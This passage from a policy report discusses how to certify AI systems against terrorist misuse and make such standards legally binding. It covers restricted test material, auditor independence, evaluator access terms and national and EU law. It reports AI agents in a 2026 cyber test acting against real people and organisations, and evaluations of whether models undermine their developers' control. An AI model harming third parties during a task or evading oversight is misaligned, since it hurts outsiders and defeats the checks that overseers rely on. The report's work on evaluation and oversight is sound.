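| Public standard | Restricted material, held by national authorities |
|---|---|
| Categories of dangerous task and the level of harm that counts | The exact steps at which an AI system's help matters most |
| The method for deriving the reference attacker, and a default attacker | The intelligence behind a national threat assessment |
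| Number, general subject and difficulty of the test questions | The questions and correct answers |
| Scoring rules and the result that triggers duties | Transcripts in which a model gave dangerous help |
| The red team's qualifications and minimum hours | Techniques that got past the safeguards |
| The required result for safeguards against a persistent attacker | The warning signs that filters and monitors look for |
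| Whether a system passed, and who tested it | Weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed |

The public column includes the result that safeguards must achieve, although governments keep the equivalent figure for explosives detectors secret. A bomber who knew the minimum quantity a detector must find would know that the machine may miss smaller amounts. A rule that at most 1 percent of attempts to get past safeguards may succeed does not show which attempts would work, and people outside the government need the figure to judge whether the requirement is strict.

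Some of the restricted material could become public later. Once a developer has fixed a weakness and other companies have checked their own models for it, a general description of it would help researchers more than attackers. Old test questions may need to stay restricted, because a question about a weapon could still be dangerous long after it stops being useful as a test.

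## Checking and certifying compliance

Publishing whether an AI system passed its tests is useful only if outsiders can trust the people who ran the tests. For most products, that trust comes from conformity assessment, meaning testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether something meets a standard. Companies can already get certificates for how they manage AI, but no recognised certificate covers how a model could help terrorists.

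### From self-declaration to recognition abroad

The simplest check is a self-declaration, in which a company examines its own product and states that it meets the standard. In a second-party check, the customer examines the product, as when a bank's engineers test a chatbot before the bank buys it. In third-party certification, an organisation independent of both company and customer examines the evidence and issues a certificate.

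Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, assess whether laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial. They also inspect one another and agree to treat each other's decisions as equivalent, so a report from a Korean laboratory can be accepted in Germany.

ISO does not certify anyone itself, but its committee on conformity assessment, ISO/CASCO, writes the rules for organisations that check compliance, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products. IEC runs four certification systems, for electrical equipment, equipment used in explosive atmospheres, electronic components and renewable energy. Under the first, a laboratory in one country can test a kettle, and certifiers in other member countries accept the result, adding tests only for national differences. IEEE's programme for AI, CertifAIEd, assesses products on transparency, accountability,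 bias and privacy, but not on whether they could help someone with weapons.

International recognition would be harder to secure for tests of whether an AI system could help build weapons than for tests of ordinary consumer products. The closest precedent is the Common Criteria arrangement, under which about 30 countries accept one another's certificates for the security of computer products. Since 2014 they have generally accepted certificates only at the lower levels of scrutiny, or where they have agreed on detailed requirements for a type of product. A country may also decline a certificate if the product is to protect classified information. States would probably accept foreign results on harmless benchmarks long before they accepted results on biological weapons. An accreditation assessor would have to see a laboratory's secret weapons questions to judge its work properly, and few governments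 would show those to a foreigner.

### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. *International Standards on AI*, from the intergovernmental organisation for legal rules on measurement (OIML), notes that ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for such certifiers. Under the general standard, a certifier may not advise a company on its management system and then certify it within two years. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI requirements, mainly on what auditors must know and how much time they must spend.

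None of this makes up for the lack of a specified weapons test in ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors read documents, interview staff and check that the company follows its own procedures, but they do not normally put questions to a model. One certificate can also cover dozens of models, including some the company has not yet trained.

Certifying a particular model would need its own scheme, a set of rules for what assessors examine, against which requirements and by which methods. The draft ISO/IEC 42007 offers a high-level framework and guidance for designing such schemes for AI systems. SC 42 is writing it with ISO/CASCO, and national bodies could collect comments until 3 November 2026. Because it is guidance, it will not oblige anyone to set up or use a scheme. A committee on terrorist misuse could still use the draft's general structure and add its own tests and thresholds.

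Some researchers think certification is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify. Cotra is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. The objection is weaker for terrorism because methods for measuring uplift are more developed, but a certifier would still need a threshold as definite as the one in the specimen scope clause.

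### How certification missed the PIP fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. EU law required an independent certifier to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. They never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

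Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court accepted that certification was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages from a certifier. Schmitt lost in Germany, while a French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

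EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years. A scheme for AI should require such visits from the start, because a court may not expect a certifier to make checks that the rules leave optional.

An AI developer could commit this kind of fraud more easily than PIP did. It could give testers a model trained without dangerous chemistry and sell customers another one under the same name. Testers could guard against this by recording the tested model's hash, a short code that changes if any of the weights change. An inspector could then compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers. Developers often compress a model before putting it into service, which also changes the hash, so testers would need the compressed version. Testers could also open ordinary customer accounts and repeat some of their test questions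 without telling the company.

### Who can test for help with weapons

Few organisations can carry out CBRN tests. Government institutes have an advantage because they can use secret information, as AISI argued in 2024. That November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint evaluation of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering its biological and cyber capabilities, among other things. The two institutes still work together, and AISI lists a joint assessment in July 2026 of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI also published two pieces of research on biological AI tools in October.

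AISI depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked leading American developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. An international certificate would be fragile if one government could stop another country's laboratory from testing a model.

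Outside government, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio evaluates models for Anthropic, and Active Site and Nemesys Insights have worked on the uplift studies described earlier. Developers have the easiest access to their own models, but also the strongest interest in a good result.

### Access terms in late 2026

The outside evaluators with the most access mostly study alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, rather than terrorism, but their terms of access still show what developers will accept. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering.

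Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in the company's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

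OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots for four organisations.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments | Six people with employee-like access; redactions but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
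| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

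The terms on interviews are also restrictive. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

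Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will publish which requests for more access OpenAI declined and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its limits as essential. A standard on terrorism risks could easily require every evaluator to make the same disclosures.

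In METR's first major report from Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe what was missing.

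Redactions would often be justified in a report on weapons, but a company has an interest in hiding bad results, so a government authority should receive the full report and decide which details to remove. Under the Transluce pilot, the unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful oversight but not a substitute for a regulator.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also objects to testing a model only shortly before release. The objection is more persuasive for loss of control, which could happen during development, than for terrorism, since most terrorists would use a released product. Early access would help weapons tests mainly by giving evaluators more time.

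### Who pays the evaluator

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace it after a bad report. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

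AI has no settled system of this kind. Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to damage its relationship with a leading developer.

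Independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had denied claiming to audit anyone. The criticism of its authority is hard to answer without a law. But METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

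### Old certificates and scarce experts

Three years is too long for an AI model's certificate to remain valid. AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and by September it was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. A certificate can also go out of date even if the model's weights stay the same. AISI has found that AI agents do better on its tests when they are allowed more computing power. If a developer raises the limit on computing power or connects the model to new tools, the old result may no longer hold.

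More frequent testing requires more experts. Suppose 20 developers each release four models a year, and experts spend 200 hours testing each model for its ability to help with each of seven things: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, cyberattacks and attack planning. That comes to 112,000 hours a year, or about 70 full-time experts. They would need security clearance and specialist knowledge, and most people who qualify already work in weapons laboratories or at AI companies.

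People also move between evaluators and developers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which calls on California to strengthen its capacity to assess AI, notes that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols. Long cooling-off periods would protect independence but shrink the already small pool of evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for evaluation firms and that UKAS certify those that meet them. This could widen the pool fairly quickly for cyber tests and more slowly for biological ones.

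### Keeping the tests themselves safe

Several evaluations caused security incidents in 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused its riskiest cyber tests.

By 1 October AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how AISI designs its tests and test environments. AISI had allowed internet access to give the agents the same tools as a real attacker. Testing without it is safer but may underestimate how much a model helps an attacker.

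Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole an access key for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill, and that someone tried and failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes it lost no sensitive information. A laboratory that holds test questions about weapons would be a more valuable target, so accreditation should cover security as well as competence. A Google-supported report by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) proposes common tiers of access, with security controls to match each tier.

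### A specimen certification clause

A scheme that dealt with these problems might include the following rules, with illustrative figures.

> The competent authority shall choose an accredited assessor for each system and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute. The certificate shall identify the tested version by a hash of its weights and state the tools, computing limit and safeguards that the assessor tested. It shall expire after 12 months, or earlier if the developer changes any of these in a way that could increase help with a listed task. The assessor shall repeat part of the test at least once a year, without notice, through ordinary customer accounts. The developer may propose redactions to the report, but the authority shall decide on them and receive the full version.

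Repeating the assessment every year would not work for open-weight models, so the assessment before release has to suffice for them. ISO and IEC's drafting rules require product standards to stay neutral about whether the manufacturer, the customer or an independent body checks compliance. Rules about who does the checking would therefore have to go in a separate certification scheme or in the law that makes the standard compulsory.

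## Making the standard compulsory in national and EU law

Legislators who make an AI standard compulsory also have to decide who may change the rule later, because ISO and IEC will keep revising their text. The standards bodies control the rule if every revision automatically becomes law, but if the law stays fixed to one edition, developers may spend years running outdated tests.

### When the standard changes

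The safest technique for a government is to cite one dated edition. US federal agencies must do this in their regulations. When an agency incorporates a document by reference, only the edition it approved becomes law. This keeps the agency in control of what the law requires, but the rule goes out of date unless the agency updates it. For more than half a century, one American workplace regulation required new overhead cranes to meet a 1967 design code.

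A law can instead require compliance with the latest edition of a standard. Revisions then take effect without any official's approval, which suits a fast-moving subject. But the national bodies that vote on an ISO standard include those of rival states, and few parliaments would let them change domestic law. Courts in several American states have refused to enforce references to future editions because only the legislature can make law.

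American toy-safety law offers a useful compromise, in which the regulator can reject updates to a compulsory standard but cannot delay them by doing nothing. In 2008 Congress required toys to meet a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission decides within 90 days that the revision would not improve safety.

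Licensing gives a regulator more room to adjust. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires licensed nuclear power plants to follow parts of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code. It cites particular editions and adds its own conditions where it finds the code inadequate. An AI regulator could adopt an ISO test method in the same way but require a larger red team than the standard specifies.

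Courts that use a standard as evidence of reasonable care can still require more than the standard does. In 1932 an American appeal court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Carrying radios was not a general custom in the industry, but they were cheap and available. An AI developer could similarly follow a published standard and still lose in court if it had left out an obvious precaution.

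| Technique | Who may change the rule | Effect of a revised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | The legislature or regulator | None until it cites the new edition |
| Latest edition | The standards body | Becomes law automatically |
| Presumption of conformity | The authority that cites the standard | No presumption until the authority cites the new edition |
| Procurement condition | The buyer, in its next contract | Existing contracts usually keep the edition they name |
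| Licence condition | The regulator, subject to appeal | Applies when the regulator changes the condition |
| Evidence of reasonable care | The court, case by case | May raise what the court expects of later conduct |

### Container seals in counter-terrorism law

Congress has already made an ISO document compulsory to prevent terrorism. On 13 October 2006 it ordered the Department of Homeland Security to issue minimum standards for securing shipping containers bound for the United States, with an interim rule due within 180 days. After the department missed the deadline, Congress added a fallback in August 2007 (6 U.S.C. § 944). If the department issued no rule by 1 April 2008, all containers in transit to the United States would have to meet ISO/PAS 17712, a specification for seals, by 15 October 2008.

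The department missed the new date too, and the fallback took effect. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Container Seals on Maritime Cargo* (2008) called the requirement "self-executing", meaning the agency did not have to write a regulation first. Each seal had to be strong, resist weather, reveal tampering and carry a unique number. The requirement covered loaded containers arriving by ship, but not tanks, open-top containers or others that could not take such a seal. Customs could fine whoever was responsible for a missing or substandard seal, and it planned to phase in the penalties.

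Five days after the notice appeared, the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department (2008) sent exporters a circular about it. Customs also uses the standard in voluntary programmes. J. J. Keller's *ISO 17712 cargo seals* (2025) explains that shippers in two of these programmes must use the seals to get fewer inspections and faster entry.

Congress did not say which edition of the specification it meant. ISO replaced the specification with a full international standard in 2010 and revised that standard in 2013. Read literally, the statute still refers to the old specification, so a shipper with an unusual seal could reasonably ask which text applies. Congress could have avoided this problem by adding a sentence about later editions.

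The fallback is the part most worth copying. If an agency could not agree on its own rule for testing AI models, an international one would apply from a date known in advance. ISO/PAS 17712 was a publicly available specification, not a full international standard, so a legislature would not have to wait for a terrorism standard to reach the highest level of consensus before using it.

The comparison has limits. Containers have to pass through a port, where a customs officer can check for a seal, but an AI model can reach users over the internet. Its behaviour under test is also much harder to measure than the strength of a bolt. Congress could rely on an existing document, whereas ISO and IEC have published nothing comparable on AI and weapons. Even for containers, seals do not help if terrorists pack the container themselves.

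### The European route

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to address weapons risks. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act leaves the details to other documents.

Article 40 of the AI Act gives harmonised standards legal effect. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, assesses the result and cites it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers. ISO and IEC standards can enter this system because, as Hennessy and Mügge explain, international agreements give the two organisations priority in developing harmonised standards. The European bodies could adopt an ISO/IEC standard on weapons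 testing and add any of the Act's requirements that it leaves out.

Developers may choose another method, but under Article 55 those that follow neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that their own approach is adequate. Following the standard is therefore the easiest way to comply, though it remains formally voluntary.

In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The Court can therefore interpret such standards. The case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that James Elliott Construction had built on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. Elliott sued for breach of contract, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice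 about the European standard for the stone. The Court also ruled that the presumption of conformity did not decide whether the stone was good enough under Irish contract law.

An AI developer that followed a cited standard would have a strong defence against the Commission, but not necessarily against victims of an attack who sued under national law.

The European standards now being drafted do not cover AI systems that could help terrorists, and they are late. The Commission requested them for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, and originally wanted them by April 2025. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes their progress as of April 2026. The quality management standard had completed its public enquiry in January. Early in the year, six other main drafts, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, had not yet entered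 public enquiry. The European standards bodies had taken exceptional measures, allowing six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies lacked standards to follow.

Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard. Companies that do not follow these specifications must justify their alternative as equivalent. The power extends to the duties on general-purpose models, but only after the Commission has requested a harmonised standard. The Commission does not appear to have requested one on weapons risks. A request would be worthwhile even if the European standards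 bodies seemed likely to fail, because the Commission could then write the specifications itself.

For now, developers mainly rely on the code of practice for general-purpose AI under Article 56. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, and the Commission must consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. But signing does not create the presumption of conformity that complying with a harmonised standard would. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU, a power it does not appear to have used. The Act does not specify how that would affect companies that have not signed.

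### American federal and state law

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies outside government unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Circular A-119 lists the criteria for such bodies, including openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. These rules do not give any agency the power to regulate dangerous AI capabilities, but if Congress told an agency to do so, the rules would favor using an ISO or IEEE standard.

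California, New York and Illinois have gone further by passing similar laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the strictest duties in all three apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

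All three laws mention international standards, but weakly. According to the text reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a large developer's published framework must describe in detail how it handles "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices". The digest of SB 53 on CalMatters contains nearly the same requirement. A company could probably satisfy this requirement by explaining why it found a particular ISO standard unsuitable. DLA Piper (2026) notes that these laws focus on transparency and reporting rather than substantive limits on development.

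The laws can still make a standard binding indirectly. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so if it promises in the framework to follow an ISO test method, breaking that promise breaks the law. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check compliance every year. However, the developer can withdraw the promise. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (an earlier text than the final Act), a company can materially change its framework without permission, but has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

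The Illinois bill could also make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's own rules. A developer may then declare that it will comply with that document instead. Until it revokes the declaration, failing to comply violates state law. An ISO standard does not qualify by itself, but federal guidance could be based on one. The guidance would also have to cover incident reporting and independent audits.

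California and New York may have other ways to give international standards legal force. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the state officials who advise California's legislature each year on updating its definitions must consider widely accepted international standards. If ISO agreed on a definition of dangerous capability, these officials could recommend that the state adopt it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York gave a new office in its financial regulator the power to make rules. The office might turn the law's mention of standards into a firmer obligation, depending on how widely it reads that power.

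Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. This would fill the main gap in the state laws, which require companies to explain their thresholds but do not set any.

### Compulsion without a standard

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, without pointing to a published standard. The company restored them on 1 July. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026)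 recounts these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

In mid-July, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that the government was testing models before it had finished the framework for doing so, and asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach". In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

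These events suggest that governments can act without a standard. Export controls worked within days, and speed may matter most in an emergency. But without a published standard, developers cannot know what test to prepare for, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating competitors alike or responding to a real danger. Publishing one would let companies and courts compare decisions with it, even if the government kept an emergency power.

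The restrictions also affected allies. MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026) reports that a British parliamentary committee saw them as evidence that even friendly countries could lose access to critical technology.

### China's mandatory standards

China can make a standard compulsory without passing a separate law for it, because its Standardization Law divides national standards into recommended and mandatory ones. Mandatory standards are reserved for purposes such as protecting life, property and national security. Nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails one. Ministries propose and draft mandatory standards, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves them or authorises another body to do so.

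China has applied this approach to AI with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September 2025, after being issued in February, together with rules from four government agencies that specify who must label what. Providers must add a visible or audible label and record in the file's metadata that AI made the content and which company provided the service. The letters of a label on a picture must be at least 5 percent as tall as the picture's shortest side, so an inspector can check compliance by measuring them.

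A test of whether an AI system helps with weapons could not be as simple, but China could use the same procedure to make one compulsory. Official Chinese guidance from 2025 already lists loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. The authorities could issue an ISO/IEC text as a mandatory national standard, with or without changes. Later ISO revisions would take effect in China only when the authorities issued a new national edition. The procedure is faster than passing a law in most legislatures, but it gives the public and the courts less opportunity to challenge a rule. This matters for a standard that a government might try to extend to political speech.

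### The argument over compulsion

Britain has one of the most experienced AI testing institutes in the world but no general law on frontier AI. In a parliamentary answer of 28 April, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the government believes the vast majority of AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use". This is sensible for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because the bank already has a regulator, but it does little about terrorism, because the user to be regulated is the terrorist.

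*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to examine models, require incident reports and stop a release. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wants targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures.

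The government has become less definite. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair on 23 September that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Nine days earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called the existing law patchy and confused, and said that developers were too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. The committee focused mainly on discrimination and privacy, but its argument that responsibility should lie with whoever can best prevent the harm applies at least as well to weapons.

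AISI's decision not to seek mandatory requirements makes sense, because if it became a regulator, companies' lawyers might insist on vetting every email to it. Parliament could avoid much of this problem by leaving AISI to test and advise, and giving a separate authority the power to enforce. Aviation has a similar division between accident investigators and regulators. Companies would still be somewhat less candid, knowing that a bad result could reach the regulator, but AISI would no longer need their permission to see a model.

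The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses worldwide, argues for voluntary standards in *AI governance and standards* (2025) on the grounds that standards, unlike other mechanisms, can evolve alongside AI and so stay relevant. A compulsory standard may indeed lock in a poor method, as the crane regulation did with a 1967 code. Companies may also withhold their best ideas from a standard if they know that competitors or prosecutors will hold them to it.

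The objection that compulsory standards are inflexible applies only to laws that cite a fixed edition. The toy-safety procedure shows that a compulsory standard can change nearly as fast as a voluntary one. The worry that compulsion would weaken the texts is harder to answer, because a committee that expects each "shall" to become law will probably negotiate it more fiercely. But a voluntary standard would still not bind the developers least willing to follow it.

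Businesses disagree too. Lehane wants a federal law that sets "clear requirements" for the most capable systems, including independent audits and incident reporting. OpenAI would benefit from one set of rules instead of fifty, and Lehane also argues that states should not have to make national security decisions for the whole country. That argument is fair for weapons tests, because state officials rarely have access to classified information or the laboratories to use it, but it is less persuasive as a reason for states to do nothing while Congress delays. *Trust but Verify* suggests that evidence from California could help the federal government write better rules.

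### Private bodies and public law

A more basic objection is that private organisations should not write law at all, because voters cannot remove a member of an ISO working group. It is a political question how much risk of a biological attack a country should accept. Hennessy and Mügge note that policymakers may like to have sensitive questions settled in technical bodies, away from public scrutiny.

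The usual reply is that the government still decides whether to adopt the standard. American constitutional law applies roughly this test. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 2025 it upheld a scheme in which a private company calculates what telephone companies must pay towards subsidised services, because the company only advises and a federal commission decides.

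This reply is weaker in practice because officials who turn to a standards body for lack of expertise are badly placed to judge its work, so approval may become a formality. The EU has tried to address this by assessing drafts and taking an active part in working groups on AI, especially on fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation, which rests partly on its independence.

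Dividing the work between the legislature and the standards body would help more than closely supervising the standards body. The *Guardrails for growth* committee thinks that decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, accountable to Parliament. The legislature should therefore set the casualty figures and the increase in an attacker's chances that triggers a duty. The standards body can then decide questions such as how many participants a trial needs or how graders should score a plan, where expertise matters most and voters are unlikely to have strong views.

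A statute that followed this division could contain the following provisions, with illustrative dates.

> A developer may release an AI system that exceeds the thresholds in this Act only if the system conforms to the edition of the standard that the authority has listed. A revision that only updates the accepted tests takes effect 90 days after the authority receives it, unless the authority decides within 60 days that the revision would weaken protection. Any other revision takes effect only after public consultation and a decision by the authority. If the authority has listed no edition by 1 January 2030, the edition current on that date applies. The authority may suspend a release for up to 30 days on evidence of an urgent danger, and must give the developer its reasons. Only the legislature may change the thresholds.

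The fallback would work only if ISO and IEC had finished a standard by 2030, so the legislature would need to check their progress before setting the date. The 30-day limit would let a government act as quickly as the Commerce Department did in June, but would require it to justify keeping a model off the market for longer.

Penalties also need to be large enough to deter violations. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developers subject to the strictest duties, those with $500 million in revenue, these maximums equal 0.2 and 0.6 percent of revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company in a close race with its competitors might choose to pay even that, so a power to stop a model's release would be more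 effective than any of these fines.

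## Making the standard binding between states

A national law on AI applies to developers in that country and foreign developers that want to sell there. It does little about a chatbot that a foreign company offers elsewhere, and the former Boko Haram members named both American and Chinese chatbots. Governments that want a standard on terrorist misuse to cover every leading developer would therefore have to bind one another to it.

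ISO, IEC and IEEE cannot make a standard binding between states. International law mostly binds states to what they have agreed, usually in a treaty, and no treaty gives these organisations authority over governments. A BSI vote for a draft does not commit Britain, because BSI is a private company and cannot sign treaties. Even at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are states, technical recommendations are voluntary, although the Union's rules on radio frequencies are a treaty. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes ISO and IEC as more promising than the Union for work on AI, partly because critics accuse the Union of letting through weak or politically motivated proposals.

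States could make an ISO or IEC standard binding through trade law, a new treaty or a UN Security Council decision. They could also pressure countries that ignore it.

### Trade law

Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must already use relevant international standards, including those that are nearly finished, as a basis for their technical regulations. They may depart from a standard only if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective. Article 2.2 lists national security and human safety among these objectives, and prohibits regulations that restrict trade more than necessary. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that serves one of the listed objectives and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, so a country that complains about it has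 to prove otherwise.

Suppose Brazil required every chatbot sold there to pass a test of whether it helps people make weapons. If Brazil took the test from an ISO/IEC standard, the United States would start at a disadvantage in any complaint against the requirement. If Brazil wrote its own test even though ISO and IEC had already published one, the United States could argue that Brazil should have used theirs.

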